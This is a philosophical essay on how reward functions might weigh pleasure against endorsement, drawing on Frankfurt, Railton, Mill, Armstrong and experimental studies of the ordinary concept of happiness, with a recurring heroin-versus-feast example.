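The person who feels a pleasure is an obvious candidate to judge it. In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described how people take sides for or against their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is the narrower desire for a first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour.

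Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to win. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, this addict lacks free will because the desire that moves her isn't the one she wants to be moved by, and she can't change it. A wanton addict has desires for and against the drug but doesn't care which wins, while a willing addict is delighted to be addicted.

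If the user's present judgement decides whether a pleasure is endorsed, R_E would probably give the same high full weight for the willing addict and little or none for the unwilling addict. The wanton has made no judgement, and it is unclear whether that should count as a refusal to endorse the pleasure. A modeller who treats it as a refusal will give the wanton's pleasure the same score as a pleasure the user detests.

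Frankfurt was writing about desires, so applying his distinction to pleasures takes a further step. An unwilling addict may think the high itself is wonderful and object only to feeling driven to seek it. Someone can also love using a drug and dislike only what comes with it. If we asked such people whether they want to be addicted, we would wrongly conclude that they reject a pleasure they endorse.

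Judgements can also conflict at higher levels. Suppose a woman grew up believing that dancing is sinful. She enjoys dancing, disapproves of her enjoyment, and wishes she could stop disapproving. Frankfurt's account of second-order attitudes gives no obvious reason to stop at the second order, and a modeller who stops there will score her dancing low, even though she might regard the disapproval as not really her own.

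### A better-informed self

People's judgements of their own pleasures may reflect ignorance, confusion or a failure to think things through. To remove these influences from judgements of what is good for someone, Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and the ability to reason flawlessly about means and ends. He then asks what this improved person, A+, would want A to want if A+ were in A's position.

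The question is about A's position because A+ may want different things for themselves. For example, A+ already has all the information there is and has no use for more, but may well want A to seek it.

Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, even though he also knows how unappealing Lonnie will find them. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, which Lonnie-Plus is well placed to recognise, and not because Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want them.

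Lonnie's case depends on consequences, which R_E is supposed to leave aside. Railton's account allows this because it defines something as intrinsically good for a person if it is in their interest without reference to any other interest. To apply R_E, one would therefore ask A+ about the pleasure of heroin apart from its effects on the user's health or income. A+ might approve of that pleasure for some people and not for others, since Railton doesn't assume that everyone has the same intrinsic interests.

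The adviser can disagree with the person's present verdict even when the pleasure leads to no harm. Suppose a singer would call the applause at his concerts one of the most genuine pleasures in his life, but doesn't know that his manager pays the audience to clap. His informed self might not want him to value that pleasure, even though it feels wonderful and he will never discover the truth.

Nobody can consult such an adviser. Rosati (1995) groups Railton's theory with similar ones by Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt as "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and describes them as providing a standard of a person's good even if people can't use it to make their choices. Railton also acknowledges that giving someone all this knowledge might change the interests one is trying to identify.

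But he thinks it is often clear how a small change in belief would affect a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Someone could approach full information through many small steps like this, as long as the order in which they learn things doesn't affect the final result. In practice, a modeller could tell people what is known about a pleasure, let them calm down, and ask again. The answers would still come from ordinary people who know a few more facts.

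### Judges who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any moral obligation to do so. If these competent judges would keep it despite the discontent that comes with it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, he considers it so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters by comparison.

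Mill requires the judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, not merely to have tried both. He thinks that people often lose the capacity for nobler pleasures through neglect, and that their preference for lesser ones is then no evidence that those are better. He also discounts choices made through weakness of character, when people take a nearer pleasure they know to be less valuable. The judges must set aside both morality and consequences when they compare the pleasures.

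Mill wants pleasures to be compared by people who can appreciate both. For heroin and feasts, this excludes most people with strong opinions about them. Someone who has never taken heroin can't be a judge, and neither can an addict who has stopped enjoying food. A first-time user who felt only nausea may not qualify either. The remaining judges would be people who have greatly enjoyed both and still could. They would also have to ignore what heroin may have done to their friends and whether they think drug use is wrong, and it is hard to know whether anyone can do that.

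Mill gives two different standards for settling disagreement among judges. He first requires agreement from "all or almost all" of them, but later says that if they differ, the majority's judgment is final. Suppose each judge independently has an 80% chance of preferring the feast. Among 100 judges, a majority for the feast is virtually certain, but the chance that at least 95 prefer it is only about 1 in 50,000. If "almost all" means 95%, the stricter standard will usually give no verdict, even when a large majority prefers the feast.

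Majority votes can also fail to produce a ranking. Take three judges who know heroin, feasts and concerts:

- Ann prefers the feast to the concert, and the concert to heroin.
- Ben prefers the concert to heroin, and heroin to the feast.
- Cara prefers heroin to the feast, and the feast to the concert.

The feast beats the concert, the concert beats heroin, and heroin beats the feast, each by two votes to one. No reward function can match all three results, because the first two require the feast to score higher than heroin and the third requires it to score lower.

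It is also debatable whether Mill's judges are endorsing pleasures at all. Crisp and Kringelbach interpret them as assessing how pleasant each experience is. On their reading, Mill uses "quantity" mainly to mean the intensity of the sensation, and a pleasure's higher quality makes it more pleasant. Listening to Weber's opera *Oberon* could therefore be more pleasant than drinking lemonade on a hot day, even if the lemonade gave a more intense sensation. If this is right, the judges are helping to measure R_P.

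Crisp and Kringelbach doubt that the higher pleasures involve a special kind of pleasantness. The brain might add the same pleasure response to very different experiences, or each kind of experience might produce pleasantness in its own way. Studies have found that food, sex, drugs, friendship and music activate overlapping brain systems, which favours the first possibility. Evolution would also be more likely to reuse an existing pleasure system than to build a new one for opera, and a common system would make it easier to choose between different pleasures. They conclude that neuroscience currently gives no support to the idea of two kinds of pleasantness, although they accept that thinking could transform how the whole experience feels. If pleasantness is all of one kind, a judge who wouldn't trade *Oberon* for any amount of lemonade is probably expressing a view about what is worth having,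 which makes the verdict suitable for R_E.

Experienced judges could disagree with someone's present verdict when that person has experienced only one of the pleasures being compared. A teenager who has never heard an opera might be sure that no pleasure could beat a computer game, while people who love both prefer the opera. The judges could also disagree with an informed adviser. An adviser who knows that a man has almost no ear for music may want him to go fishing, even though the judges prefer opera. Their preference reflects what suits most people who can enjoy both opera and fishing, and he is not one of those people.

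### Common judgement

Common judgement is what most people in a community would say about a pleasure if asked to judge it. It is the easiest verdict to collect and requires the least of the judges, who need not have felt the pleasure, have thought about it for long, or have anything in common with the person who feels it. It also covers the pleasures of infants, animals and Frankfurt's wanton, none of whom judge their own.

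The willing addict endorses his pleasure but most of his neighbours presumably don't, so common judgement can conflict with the person's own. *Pleasure and addiction* (2013) discusses Foddy and Savulescu's theory that addiction is just a strong appetite for pleasure. They argue that lives devoted to pleasure can be autonomous and rational, and that addicts suffer largely because other people disapprove of such lives. If they are right, common disapproval could lower heroin's score twice, first by making the user's life less pleasant, which would also lower R_P, and then by leaving whatever pleasure remains unendorsed.

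Common judgement can also conflict with the informed adviser's. Railton accepts that some people may have an objective interest in things that others find wrong or repulsive, because some people may by nature need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. He prefers to call such things immoral or ugly rather than deny that they could be good for anyone. For example, a man might find his deepest contentment in watching terrible television all day. His neighbours might say this is not real enjoyment, but an adviser who knew his temperament and alternatives might recommend it.

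Mill's judges and the community disagree most easily about unfamiliar pleasures. Most people in a town might think nobody could truly enjoy fermented shark, although none of them has tried it. If nearly everyone who has eaten and can appreciate both the shark and fresh cod prefers the shark, Mill's test ranks the shark above the cod, contrary to common judgement.

R_E is therefore a family of reward functions, and a modeller has to specify whose endorsement counts. The choice matters particularly for heroin. A willing addict endorses the pleasure it gives and the community probably doesn't, but nobody knows whether a fully informed adviser or a panel of qualified judges would.

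### Wanting, liking and approving

*Acknowledging human preference types to support value* divides preferences into wanting, liking and approving. Endorsement is a kind of approving, so this division helps to distinguish it from the urge to act (wanting) and the pleasure felt (liking).

The three can occur in any combination. Most of the examples below come from that proposal, and the last column assumes that R_E relies on the person's own approval.

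| Liked | Wanted | Approved | Example | Rewarded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Being in love | R_P and R_E |
| Yes | Yes | No | Heroin, for an addict who enjoys it but wants to quit | R_P only |
| Yes | No | Yes | A hobby one enjoys but rarely gets round to | R_P and R_E |
| Yes | No | No | Foie gras, for someone who feels no urge to eat it and thinks it cruel | R_P only |
| No | Yes | Yes | Running, before the runner's high | Neither |
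| No | Yes | No | A drug that the addict no longer enjoys | Neither |
| No | No | Yes | Working | Neither |
| No | No | No | Torture | Neither |

The two functions differ only where someone likes a thing without approving of it. Wanting affects neither function, so an addict's drug moves from the second row to the sixth when the addict stops enjoying it, even if the craving is as strong as ever. Heroin belongs in the fourth row for someone who has never taken it, feels no urge to and thinks it repugnant, but would enjoy it.

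*Acknowledging human preference types to support value* treats the examples as evidence that the three are independent. The examples show that any one can occur without the others, but not that this is common. Under the proposal, the three also affect each other, and people may get more pleasure from things they approve of. This is a problem for R_E because it can count approval twice. If someone enjoys a feast more because they think well of such evenings, their approval raises the pleasure that R_P measures, and then affects how much of that pleasure R_E keeps.

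The scheme also depends on a technical sense of "wanting". One reader objects that a soldier may obey an order that he neither likes, wants nor approves of. By the proposal's definition, he must in some sense want to obey, because wanting always comes before action. This meaning is far from the ordinary one and covers cravings, habits and obedience.

*Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, an earlier essay on why minds would have both wanting and liking, proposes that liking is how positive reinforcement feels. It concedes that formal research treats the two as separate systems with different evolutionary origins. Approving also seems to reinforce behaviour, but only weakly. Someone who approves of learning Swahili will find it easy to tell friends about the plan, since talking takes almost no effort, but approval alone is rarely enough to outweigh the much greater effort of studying.

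People can use the easy acts to influence the hard ones. A dieter may avoid buying sweets because he knows he would eat them at home, and someone who has told her friends about learning Swahili will be embarrassed if she gives up. On this account, an addict who promises to quit and then takes another dose may have been entirely sincere, because approval was enough to produce the promise but not to overcome the craving.

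### Gratification

People also value the way they do things. Some discussions of human values use "gratification" for the value a person finds in the details of a process rather than in its outcome. A chess player may want to win with a bold new strategy rather than by exploiting a loophole in the rules. A student may want to understand a proof herself even if she is already certain it is correct. Other examples are small rituals, such as eating a favourite meal in a particular order or avoiding the cracks in the pavement.

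Gratification resembles endorsed enjoyment because both can depend on how a feeling came about, but neither implies the other. Someone who gets some satisfaction from stepping over the cracks but thinks the habit is silly has gratification without endorsement. Someone who enjoys a massage and thinks it a good pleasure, but doesn't care how the masseur goes about it, has endorsed enjoyment without gratification. People also usually need to take part themselves to get gratification, so the student wouldn't be satisfied if somebody else understood the proof for her.

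A gratifying activity is often only mildly enjoyable and is seldom the most pleasant thing the person could be doing, so gratifications are not the same as pleasures. Some gratifications may really be preferences about outcomes, such as feeling independent or seeming clever, since an outcome can include almost anything about how it was reached.

Suppose the student gets 3 units of pleasure from working through the proof and would get 6 from watching a film, but chooses the proof because she wants to do it herself. Even if she approves completely of both pleasures, R_E gives the film the higher score, because her approval can't raise the proof's score above 3. Gratification and endorsed pleasure can also differ for a heroin addict, who might be gratified by the careful way he prepares each dose, and take pride in it, without endorsing the pleasure of the high.

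## How endorsement changes the ranking

Once a modeller has decided whose endorsement counts, they still need a rule for combining it with pleasure. Suppose the judges score their endorsement of each pleasure from 0 (no credit) to 1 (full acceptance). A dose of heroin gives 9 units of pleasure, which they endorse at 0.1, and a feast gives 6 units, which they endorse at 0.9. These numbers are invented, as are all the scores, weights and endorsements in the examples below.

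R_P ranks the heroin first, by 9 to 6. The simplest version of R_E multiplies each pleasure, p, by its endorsement, e:

R_E = e × p

The heroin then scores 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the feast scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the order reverses.

### Multiplying

Under this rule the feast comes first whenever

e(heroin) × 9 < e(feast) × 6

and dividing both sides by 9 × e(feast) gives

e(heroin) / e(feast) < 6/9

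For the feast to rank first, the heroin's endorsement must therefore be less than two-thirds of the feast's. In the example it is one-ninth, and the feast would still rank first if the judges raised the heroin's endorsement to 0.5. Endorsement can change the order only if people think worse of some pleasures than of others. If a puritan endorses every bodily pleasure at 0.1, the heroin still ranks first, by 0.9 to 0.6.

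The condition gets harder to meet as the heroin gets more pleasant. At 54 units the heroin ties with the feast, and at 100 units it scores 10 and ranks first again. Someone who believes that no amount of drug pleasure could outweigh a good dinner can express this by multiplying only if they set the heroin's endorsement to exactly 0.

Multiplying also makes a single comparison depend on where zero lies. Suppose the modeller has been scoring an evening that feels neither good nor bad at 5.9, then discovers that it should score 0. Subtracting 5.9 from each pleasure score leaves the heroin with 3.1 units and the feast with 0.1, so their endorsed scores become 0.31 and 0.09. The heroin now ranks first, although neither the judges' views nor the gap between the two pleasures has changed.

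The modeller has to multiply each pleasure by the endorsement of that same pleasure. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, imagines someone who enjoys some chocolate while reading poetry they don't enjoy, and denies that this person is having a higher pleasure. Suppose the poem gives 0 units of pleasure and the chocolate 4, and the reader endorses enjoying poetry at 0.9 and enjoying chocolate at 0.1. Multiplying each pleasure by its own endorsement gives 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. Multiplying the total pleasure by the average endorsement gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, because the high endorsement of enjoying poetry raises the score for the chocolate.

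Pains need different treatment from pleasures. A mourner might endorse her grief at a funeral at 0.9 and her sulk over a lost card game at 0.1. If each feeling scores −5, multiplying by endorsement gives −4.5 for the grief and −0.5 for the sulk, so the grief counts as far worse because she approves of it. Hurka observes that unpleasant attitudes can be fitting, such as being pained by an innocent person's pain, and it would be odd to penalise people for having them. The easiest fix is to weight only pleasures by endorsement and count every pain in full.

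### Adding, or setting a threshold

A modeller could instead add endorsement to pleasure:

score = p + w × e

Here w is the number of units of pleasure that full endorsement is worth. The feast ranks above the heroin when 6 + 0.9w > 9 + 0.1w, that is, when w > 3.75. With w = 5 the feast wins 10.5 to 9.5, and with w = 3 it loses 8.7 to 9.3. Adding the two terms therefore makes the ranking depend on an exchange rate between pleasure and endorsement, which multiplying doesn't require.

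Units matter for the same reason. If the modeller rescores pleasure out of 100 instead of 10 without changing w, the heroin ranks first, 90.5 to 64.5. Under multiplication, both scores would be ten times larger and their order would stay the same.

Another rule uses a threshold, counting pleasure in full if endorsement reaches some level, such as 0.5, and not at all otherwise. The heroin then scores 0 and the feast 6. The table compares the three rules, using a weight of 5 for the additive rule and a threshold of 0.5.

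| Experience | Pleasure | Endorsement | Multiplying | Adding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Feast | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Very intense heroin | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 100.5 | 0 |
| Approved task with no pleasure | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Only the threshold keeps the very intense heroin below the feast. But with a threshold, small differences in endorsement can have huge effects. If the judges' endorsement rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the intense heroin's score jumps from 0 to 100. The threshold also scores all disapproved pleasures the same, so it gives no basis for choosing between two of them. Above the cut-off, it ignores how strongly the judges approve, so a pleasure of 9 that they barely endorse beats the feast. A modeller can fix this last fault by multiplying as well, so that pleasures below the threshold score 0 and the rest score e ×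 p.

Adding is the only one of the three rules that rewards a task nobody enjoys. Filling in a tax return could earn 4.5 units because people think it worth doing. Adding is a reasonable way to score what people value overall, but it isn't a version of R_E.

Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask how pleasure combines with objective goods, such as knowledge and achievement, to make a life good. An objective good is supposed to be worth having whatever anyone thinks of it, so it differs from an endorsed good, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Hurka points out that if the values of pleasure and objective goods are added together, a life of eating chocolate or rolling in the mud could be ideal, provided these pleasures were intense enough.

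Hurka considers a balancing rule, under which an extra unit of one good counts for more when a person has less of it than of the other. Taking the square root of pleasure before adding is a crude way to get part of this effect. With a score of √p + 5e, the heroin must give about 42 units of pleasure to outrank the feast, compared with just over 10 under plain addition. A large enough pleasure still ranks higher, and Hurka accepts that this is also true of balancing in theory.

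Other views require both ingredients. As Hurka explains, Parfit suggested that pleasure and objective goods might each have little or no value without the other, and Shelly Kagan has explored the idea that being well off means enjoying objective goods. On Kagan's version, these goods add nothing to well-being unless one enjoys them, and other enjoyments add a little at most. Multiplying has roughly this structure, since a zero for either ingredient makes the result zero. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy as separate elements and denies that they must be combined before they can improve a life, which supports adding instead.

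Delaney (2018), in *Taking Pleasure in the Good and Well-Being*, raises a difficulty for multiplying a pleasure by the value of its object. Some harmless pleasures have no connection with any objective good. If their objects are worth 0, multiplying implies that these pleasures add nothing to a person's well-being, which he finds counterintuitive. R_E has the same difficulty with a pleasure that people regard as neither good nor bad, if it scores neutral endorsement as 0.

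Delaney mentions one repair, which is to add 1 before multiplying. For endorsement, this would give p × (1 + e). The heroin then scores 9.9 and the feast 11.4, so the feast still ranks higher, and a pleasure that nobody endorses keeps all its value. But the multiplier now runs only from 1 to 2, so any pleasure more than twice as strong as the feast beats it, even if everyone endorses the feast and nobody endorses the other pleasure. This may suit someone who thinks of endorsement as a bonus, but not someone who thinks that some pleasures should hardly count.

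### Reversal without endorsement

The feast can overtake the heroin under R_P as well, if the comparison covers more than one evening. Suppose that because of tolerance each dose gives half as much pleasure as the one before. The total after n doses is

9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 × (1 − (1/2)ⁿ)

which gets ever closer to 18 without reaching it. If every feast gives 6, two doses still beat two feasts, by 13.5 to 12, but three feasts beat three doses, by 18 to 15.75. Four feasts total 24, more than any number of doses could give. Feasts may pall too, but if each is 10% less pleasant than the last, four of them still come to about 20.6.

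None of this includes withdrawal. Nelson's (2020) dissertation on hedonism about welfare discusses an austere version on which one can in principle calculate the welfare in a life by subtracting its total pain from its total pleasure. On this view, six days of withdrawal at −3 a day would cancel all the pleasure the heroin could provide.

The result depends on the harsh assumption that pleasure halves with each dose. If each dose loses only 10%, the limit on total pleasure is 90 instead of 18, and the heroin stays ahead of the same number of unfading feasts until the tenth. The actual rate is uncertain, and pleasure may not decline steadily, since people with opioid addiction have recalled more pleasure after becoming dependent than at first use.

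Someone who ranks a life of feasts above a life of heroin could therefore be applying R_P to the whole of each life, without thinking that the pleasure of heroin is fake. Multiplying by endorsement gives the same ranking by a much wider margin. If each dose gives half the pleasure of the one before and the judges endorse every dose at 0.1, any number of doses is worth less than 1.8 in total, while a single feast is worth 5.4.

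We can isolate the effect of endorsement by considering a harmless drug that gives 9 units of pleasure every time. R_P ranks any number of doses above the same number of feasts, so anyone who still prefers the feasts isn't judging by pleasure alone.

### Changing one feature at a time

If the judges endorse a harmless version of heroin at 0.8 instead of 0.1, the dose scores 7.2 under multiplication and ranks above the feast again. That would mean they objected to ordinary heroin mainly because of its consequences. If they endorsed the harmless version at only 0.3, it would score 2.7 and stay below the feast.

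How much the judges endorse the harmless version also affects the score of ordinary heroin. Suppose they would endorse the harmless version at 0.5, and the aftermath of an ordinary dose lowers the score by 8 units. Ordinary heroin then scores 0.5 × 9 − 8 = −3.5. Using the original endorsement of 0.1 would give 0.1 × 9 − 8 = −7.1. The judges had already lowered that endorsement because of the harm, so subtracting the aftermath as well counts the harm twice.

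Diamorphine is the medical name for heroin, and British doctors prescribe it for severe pain. Suppose a patient recovering from surgery and a recreational user take the same dose and feel the same 9 units of warmth. If the judges endorse the patient's pleasure at 0.7 and the user's at 0.1, neither the chemical nor the feeling can explain the difference. The judges may care why someone takes the drug, or whether a doctor supervises it. Asking them about a person who treats agonising back pain with heroin bought on the street could separate these two explanations.

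The judges might also be approving of the treatment rather than the pleasure. Relief that only brings the patient back to neutral adds nothing to R_E, so R_E depends on what people think of any warmth that remains once the pain has gone.

Food can lose endorsement too. A man enjoys the same feast as much as everyone else, but the next morning he calls it a binge and regrets it. If he would have endorsed the pleasure at 0.9 while eating but endorses it at only 0.1 now, the feast's score falls from 5.4 to 0.6, below ordinary heroin's score of 0.9. If he regrets the effect on his weight, a feast with no calories should restore his endorsement, but it wouldn't if he dislikes having eaten without restraint. R_P instead counts his regret as a separate unpleasant experience. If the regret scores −2, the feast and the morning after total 4.

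Deception can leave a pleasure unchanged but alter how much a well-informed judge would endorse it. Suppose a vegetarian enjoys a stew at the feast because the host has assured her that it contains no meat. The stew does contain meat, but she never finds out. She endorses her pleasure at 0.9, but would probably endorse it much less if she knew. Another guest enjoys a cheap wine that the host has poured from an expensive bottle. His pleasure also depends on a false belief, but if he learned the truth, he might laugh and think no worse of the evening. If people judge the two cases differently, the effect of a false belief on endorsement depends on whether it concerns something the person cares about.

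A modeller therefore can't give heroin one fixed endorsement score and food another, because the right score for either can depend on why someone takes it, what they know about it and when they judge it. As the modeller includes more of this detail, each answer can be used to score fewer cases.

### Weights and endorsements

The rules so far give each pleasure a single endorsement, but people often hold several conflicting views of the same pleasure. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (Armstrong, 2018) proposes a way to combine them, so that an artificial intelligence can turn one person's inconsistent values into a consistent reward function.

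His main example is someone who enjoys bacon but wants to stay slim. There is a bacon reward, R_b, and a slimness reward, R_s. Always indulging makes R_b = 1 and R_s = 0, and never indulging does the reverse. The person also has values, which are statements they might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". Each value has a weight, from 0 to 100, for how strongly the person holds it. It also has an endorsement, from −1 to 1, for how far it favours or opposes a given reward. The combined reward is

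R = w₁ × e₁ × R_b + w₂ × e₂ × R_s

where w₁ and e₁ belong to the value about bacon, and w₂ and e₂ to the value about slimness. The scheme multiplies within each term and then adds the terms together.

Suppose the weights are 60 for bacon and 40 for slimness, and each value fully endorses its own reward. Always indulging scores 60 and never indulging scores 40. Eating bacon occasionally might give R_b = 0.6 and R_s = 0.8, for a total of 36 + 32 = 68, which beats both extremes. Under this scheme, a compromise can rank highest without anyone having to decide which of the two values is the real one.

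Now suppose the person also thinks, "I'm not worried about my weight." This counts against the slimness reward, R_s, but it isn't a wish to be fat. Armstrong explained to a confused reader that wanting to be thin endorses R_s, wanting to be fat endorses its opposite, −R_s, and not wanting to care about one's weight negatively endorses both.

Slimness starts with a coefficient of 40. If the person wants to be fat with a weight of 50, the coefficient becomes 40 − 50 = −10, so staying slim now lowers their reward. If they instead want not to care about being slim, with the same weight of 50, the coefficient falls only to 0. In both cases they should eat the bacon. The two cases differ when the person can be slim without giving anything up, as with the liposuction Armstrong imagines, which has no downsides. Someone who wants not to care has no reason to accept or refuse it, if they have no other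 view about surgery, but someone who wants to be fat has a reason to refuse.

Under R_E as defined here, a person who doesn't want the pleasure of heroin to count can reduce its score to 0 but no lower, because refusing to endorse a pleasure only stops it from counting. A person who thinks the pleasure degrading and wants to be without it is endorsing its opposite, which would require a negative score. If R_E allowed an endorsement of −0.5, a dose that gave 9 units of pleasure would score −4.5 and one that gave 100 units would score −50, so the drug would score worse the better it felt.

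*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the approach to a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot also has some odd preferences about objects on a conveyor belt, and a meta-preference (a preference about its preferences) that only those involving bins should matter. The meta-preference's weight looks small beside the conveyor-belt rewards, but it eliminates them entirely because it lowers the weights of other preferences. These weights are small even where the rewards are large, and they can't go below zero.

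Endorsement gives another answer to the problem of very intense pleasures. Suppose a user's liking for heroin has a weight of 30 and their refusal to endorse it has a weight of 40. The liking drops to 0, so heroin scores 0 whether it gives 9 units of pleasure or 100. This works like a threshold, except that the cut-off is where the person's disapproval outweighs their liking, so the modeller doesn't have to choose a number. If the refusal has a weight of only 20, the liking keeps a weight of 10, and 100 units of pleasure score 1,000. A feast that gives 6 units with a weight of 30 scores 180, so heroin ranks first again.

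Values can also endorse or reject other values. The woman's enjoyment of dancing might have a weight of 30, her disapproval of that enjoyment 20, and her wish not to disapprove 15. Armstrong suggests putting the values in some order, letting each one adjust the weights of those after it, with no weight falling below zero, and then averaging the results over every possible order. If each attitude fully rejects the one it targets, her enjoyment gets a final weight of 22.5. Without her wish not to disapprove, it would be 20.

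Starting with her highest judgement and working down would give 25, because her wish would first cut the disapproval from 20 to 5, and the disapproval would then cut the enjoyment from 30 to 25. It is hard to say which answer is correct. Armstrong admits that he makes some arbitrary choices, since he wants an adequate method rather than an elegant one. By "adequate" he means that the result isn't disastrous by the person's current values, and that strongly held values have a strong influence unless the person's other values firmly oppose them.

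Sometimes a person has no view yet. Someone who has never thought about liposuction might reject it after hearing that lazy people use it to cheat, and accept it after hearing that efficient people use it to optimise. Armstrong proposes that the machine predict how strongly the person would hold the value in various possible futures and average the results, giving less weight to later dates. He includes only futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the machine, and concedes that he hasn't yet defined these futures properly. The average can also match none of the possible futures. For example, if a value is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, the machine uses 5.

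The same predictions can also reveal mistaken values. Someone may want to be slim only because they expect it to make them happier. Armstrong would let the machine consider impossible futures, including one where the person miraculously becomes slim but no happier. If they would then stop caring about slimness, it should get a low weight and happiness a high one. The harmless heroin case is a similar test.

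In *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), Armstrong says that pleasure and enjoyment don't match preferences perfectly. He treats enjoyment as one more way of ranking states of the world, and lets people's meta-preferences determine how far to endorse hedonism. For a committed hedonist who endorses every pleasure at 1, R_E would give the same ranking as R_P, with the heroin at 9 and the feast at 6. For someone who shares the judges' opinions, R_E would reverse the ranking, with the heroin at 0.9 and the feast at 5.4. On this approach, R_P is the special case of R_E that suits people who think all pleasures are equally worth having.

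## What people say counts as real happiness

The last section used judges with made-up opinions. A modeller who wants R_E to follow common judgement needs evidence of what people actually think, and the closest evidence comes from studies of happiness. In these studies, psychologists and philosophers describe someone who feels good while living badly or being deceived, and ask people whether that person is happy.

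Whether someone is happy is a different question from whether their pleasure is genuine. A man can get genuine pleasure from a cigar without being happy, since happiness usually covers more of a life than one cigar. But if people won't call a woman happy even though she feels wonderful, they are treating her good feelings roughly as R_E treats the pleasure of heroin.

### Feeling good while living badly

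Psychologists usually define happiness as having frequent pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones and satisfaction with one's life. Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011), in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, tested whether ordinary English speakers use the word this way. Some participants read about Maria, a caring woman with a great family life and meaningful friendships. Others read about a vapid Maria with no real friends and no goals beyond parties and social status. Both Marias enjoyed their days and felt there was nothing they would rather be doing, but participants were much more willing to call the first one happy. The difference was very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations.

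Other participants read about versions of the two women who felt terrible and regarded their lives as failures. They judged both women unhappy, with no significant difference between them. People therefore judged Maria less happy when her life was shallow, but didn't judge her any less unhappy when her life was good.

Phillips and colleagues found a similar difference between love and lust. In their example, Susan can't imagine spending her life with anyone but her boyfriend. Participants were less willing to say that she loved him if he was cruel, irresponsible and missing a few teeth, but about as willing to say that she lusted after him. People seem to judge lust much as R_P scores pleasure, by the person's state alone, but when they judge love or happiness, they also consider whether that state is a good one to be in.

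Readers might have imagined the two Marias feeling differently, despite the same description, because their lives are so different. A study in *The Good in Happiness* by Phillips, Nyholm and Liao (2014) has the same problem. In it, 182 American undergraduates read about a doctor who found his work fulfilling but often upsetting. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated his happiness 4.63 on average if he worked for the Red Cross and 3.54 if he worked in a Nazi death camp.

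Phillips and colleagues therefore gave another 71 students a single story about Bruce, a gay man from a religious home who has started seeing someone he likes and doesn't want to change anything about his life. Students who thought his lifestyle immoral rated his happiness 3.83 on average, and those who didn't rated it 5.02. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much distress they thought he felt. If R_E takes its endorsements from judgements like these, it will score Bruce's pleasures lower in a town where people disapprove of his lifestyle.

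The largest set of experiments is in *True Happiness* by Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017). One story is about Sarah, a nurse who almost always feels good and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives sick children vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other she poisons them with vitamins containing pesticide, and likes to think about their deaths as she falls asleep.

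In the first study, 294 members of the public and 299 people from academic mailing lists rated characters like Sarah. Participants who read only one version gave the good characters 6.34 for happiness and the bad ones 5.44, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The difference was almost as large (6.48 and 5.63) among those who read both versions and could see that only the morality differed. Experts on happiness showed the same pattern, although the standard definition in their field leaves morality out.

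People might simply be reluctant to credit a bad person with something good. To test this, Phillips and colleagues showed 125 people a short lecture linking happiness either to creativity and good health or to selfishness and poor health. The second version lowered people's opinion of happiness, but those who saw it still rated bad characters as less happy, by about as much as those who saw the first.

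The ratings also didn't fall steadily as the characters became more immoral. In a study of 201 people, participants rated a violent white supremacist slightly happier (5.74) than a shallow liar who used people to get ahead (5.23). They may have thought the white supremacist's life had more meaning, or imagined that he felt less remorse. Either way, a modeller can't predict how happy people will say someone is from how immoral they think he is.

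These results could mean that people doubt bad characters feel good, or that they accept the feeling but won't call it happiness. Phillips and colleagues asked some of 203 participants whether a character "is happy" and others whether the character "feels good". A bad life lowered the "is happy" rating from 6.59 to 5.87 but barely changed the "feels good" rating, which went from 6.60 to 6.57. In a further study of 403 people, some participants showed how the character felt by choosing from a row of faces ranging from miserable to delighted. The character's morality had no significant effect on their choice.

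On average, people fully accept that bad characters feel good but are a little less ready to call them happy, though these characters' happiness ratings still averaged well above the middle of the scale. People treat poverty differently. When 400 participants rated characters without knowing how they felt, those with poor or otherwise unpleasant lives averaged 2.57 for happiness, and those with comfortable lives 5.76. When the story said that the characters felt good and were satisfied, this gap shrank to 0.29 points and was no longer significant, while the gap between morally good and bad characters shrank only to 1.36 points. Poverty seems to lower the ratings only because people take it as a sign that someone feels bad, whereas immorality lowers them even when people know how the character feels.

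Participants who read the same story therefore provide evidence for R_P when asked "Does she feel good?" and for something closer to R_E when asked "Is she happy?"

### The average and the majority

A minority of participants can produce an average difference. In Kneer and Haybron's *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (2023), 67% of the participants who read both versions of a story gave the good and bad characters identical happiness ratings. If the other third produced the whole average gap of 0.85 points, they must have rated the bad character about 2.6 points lower on average.

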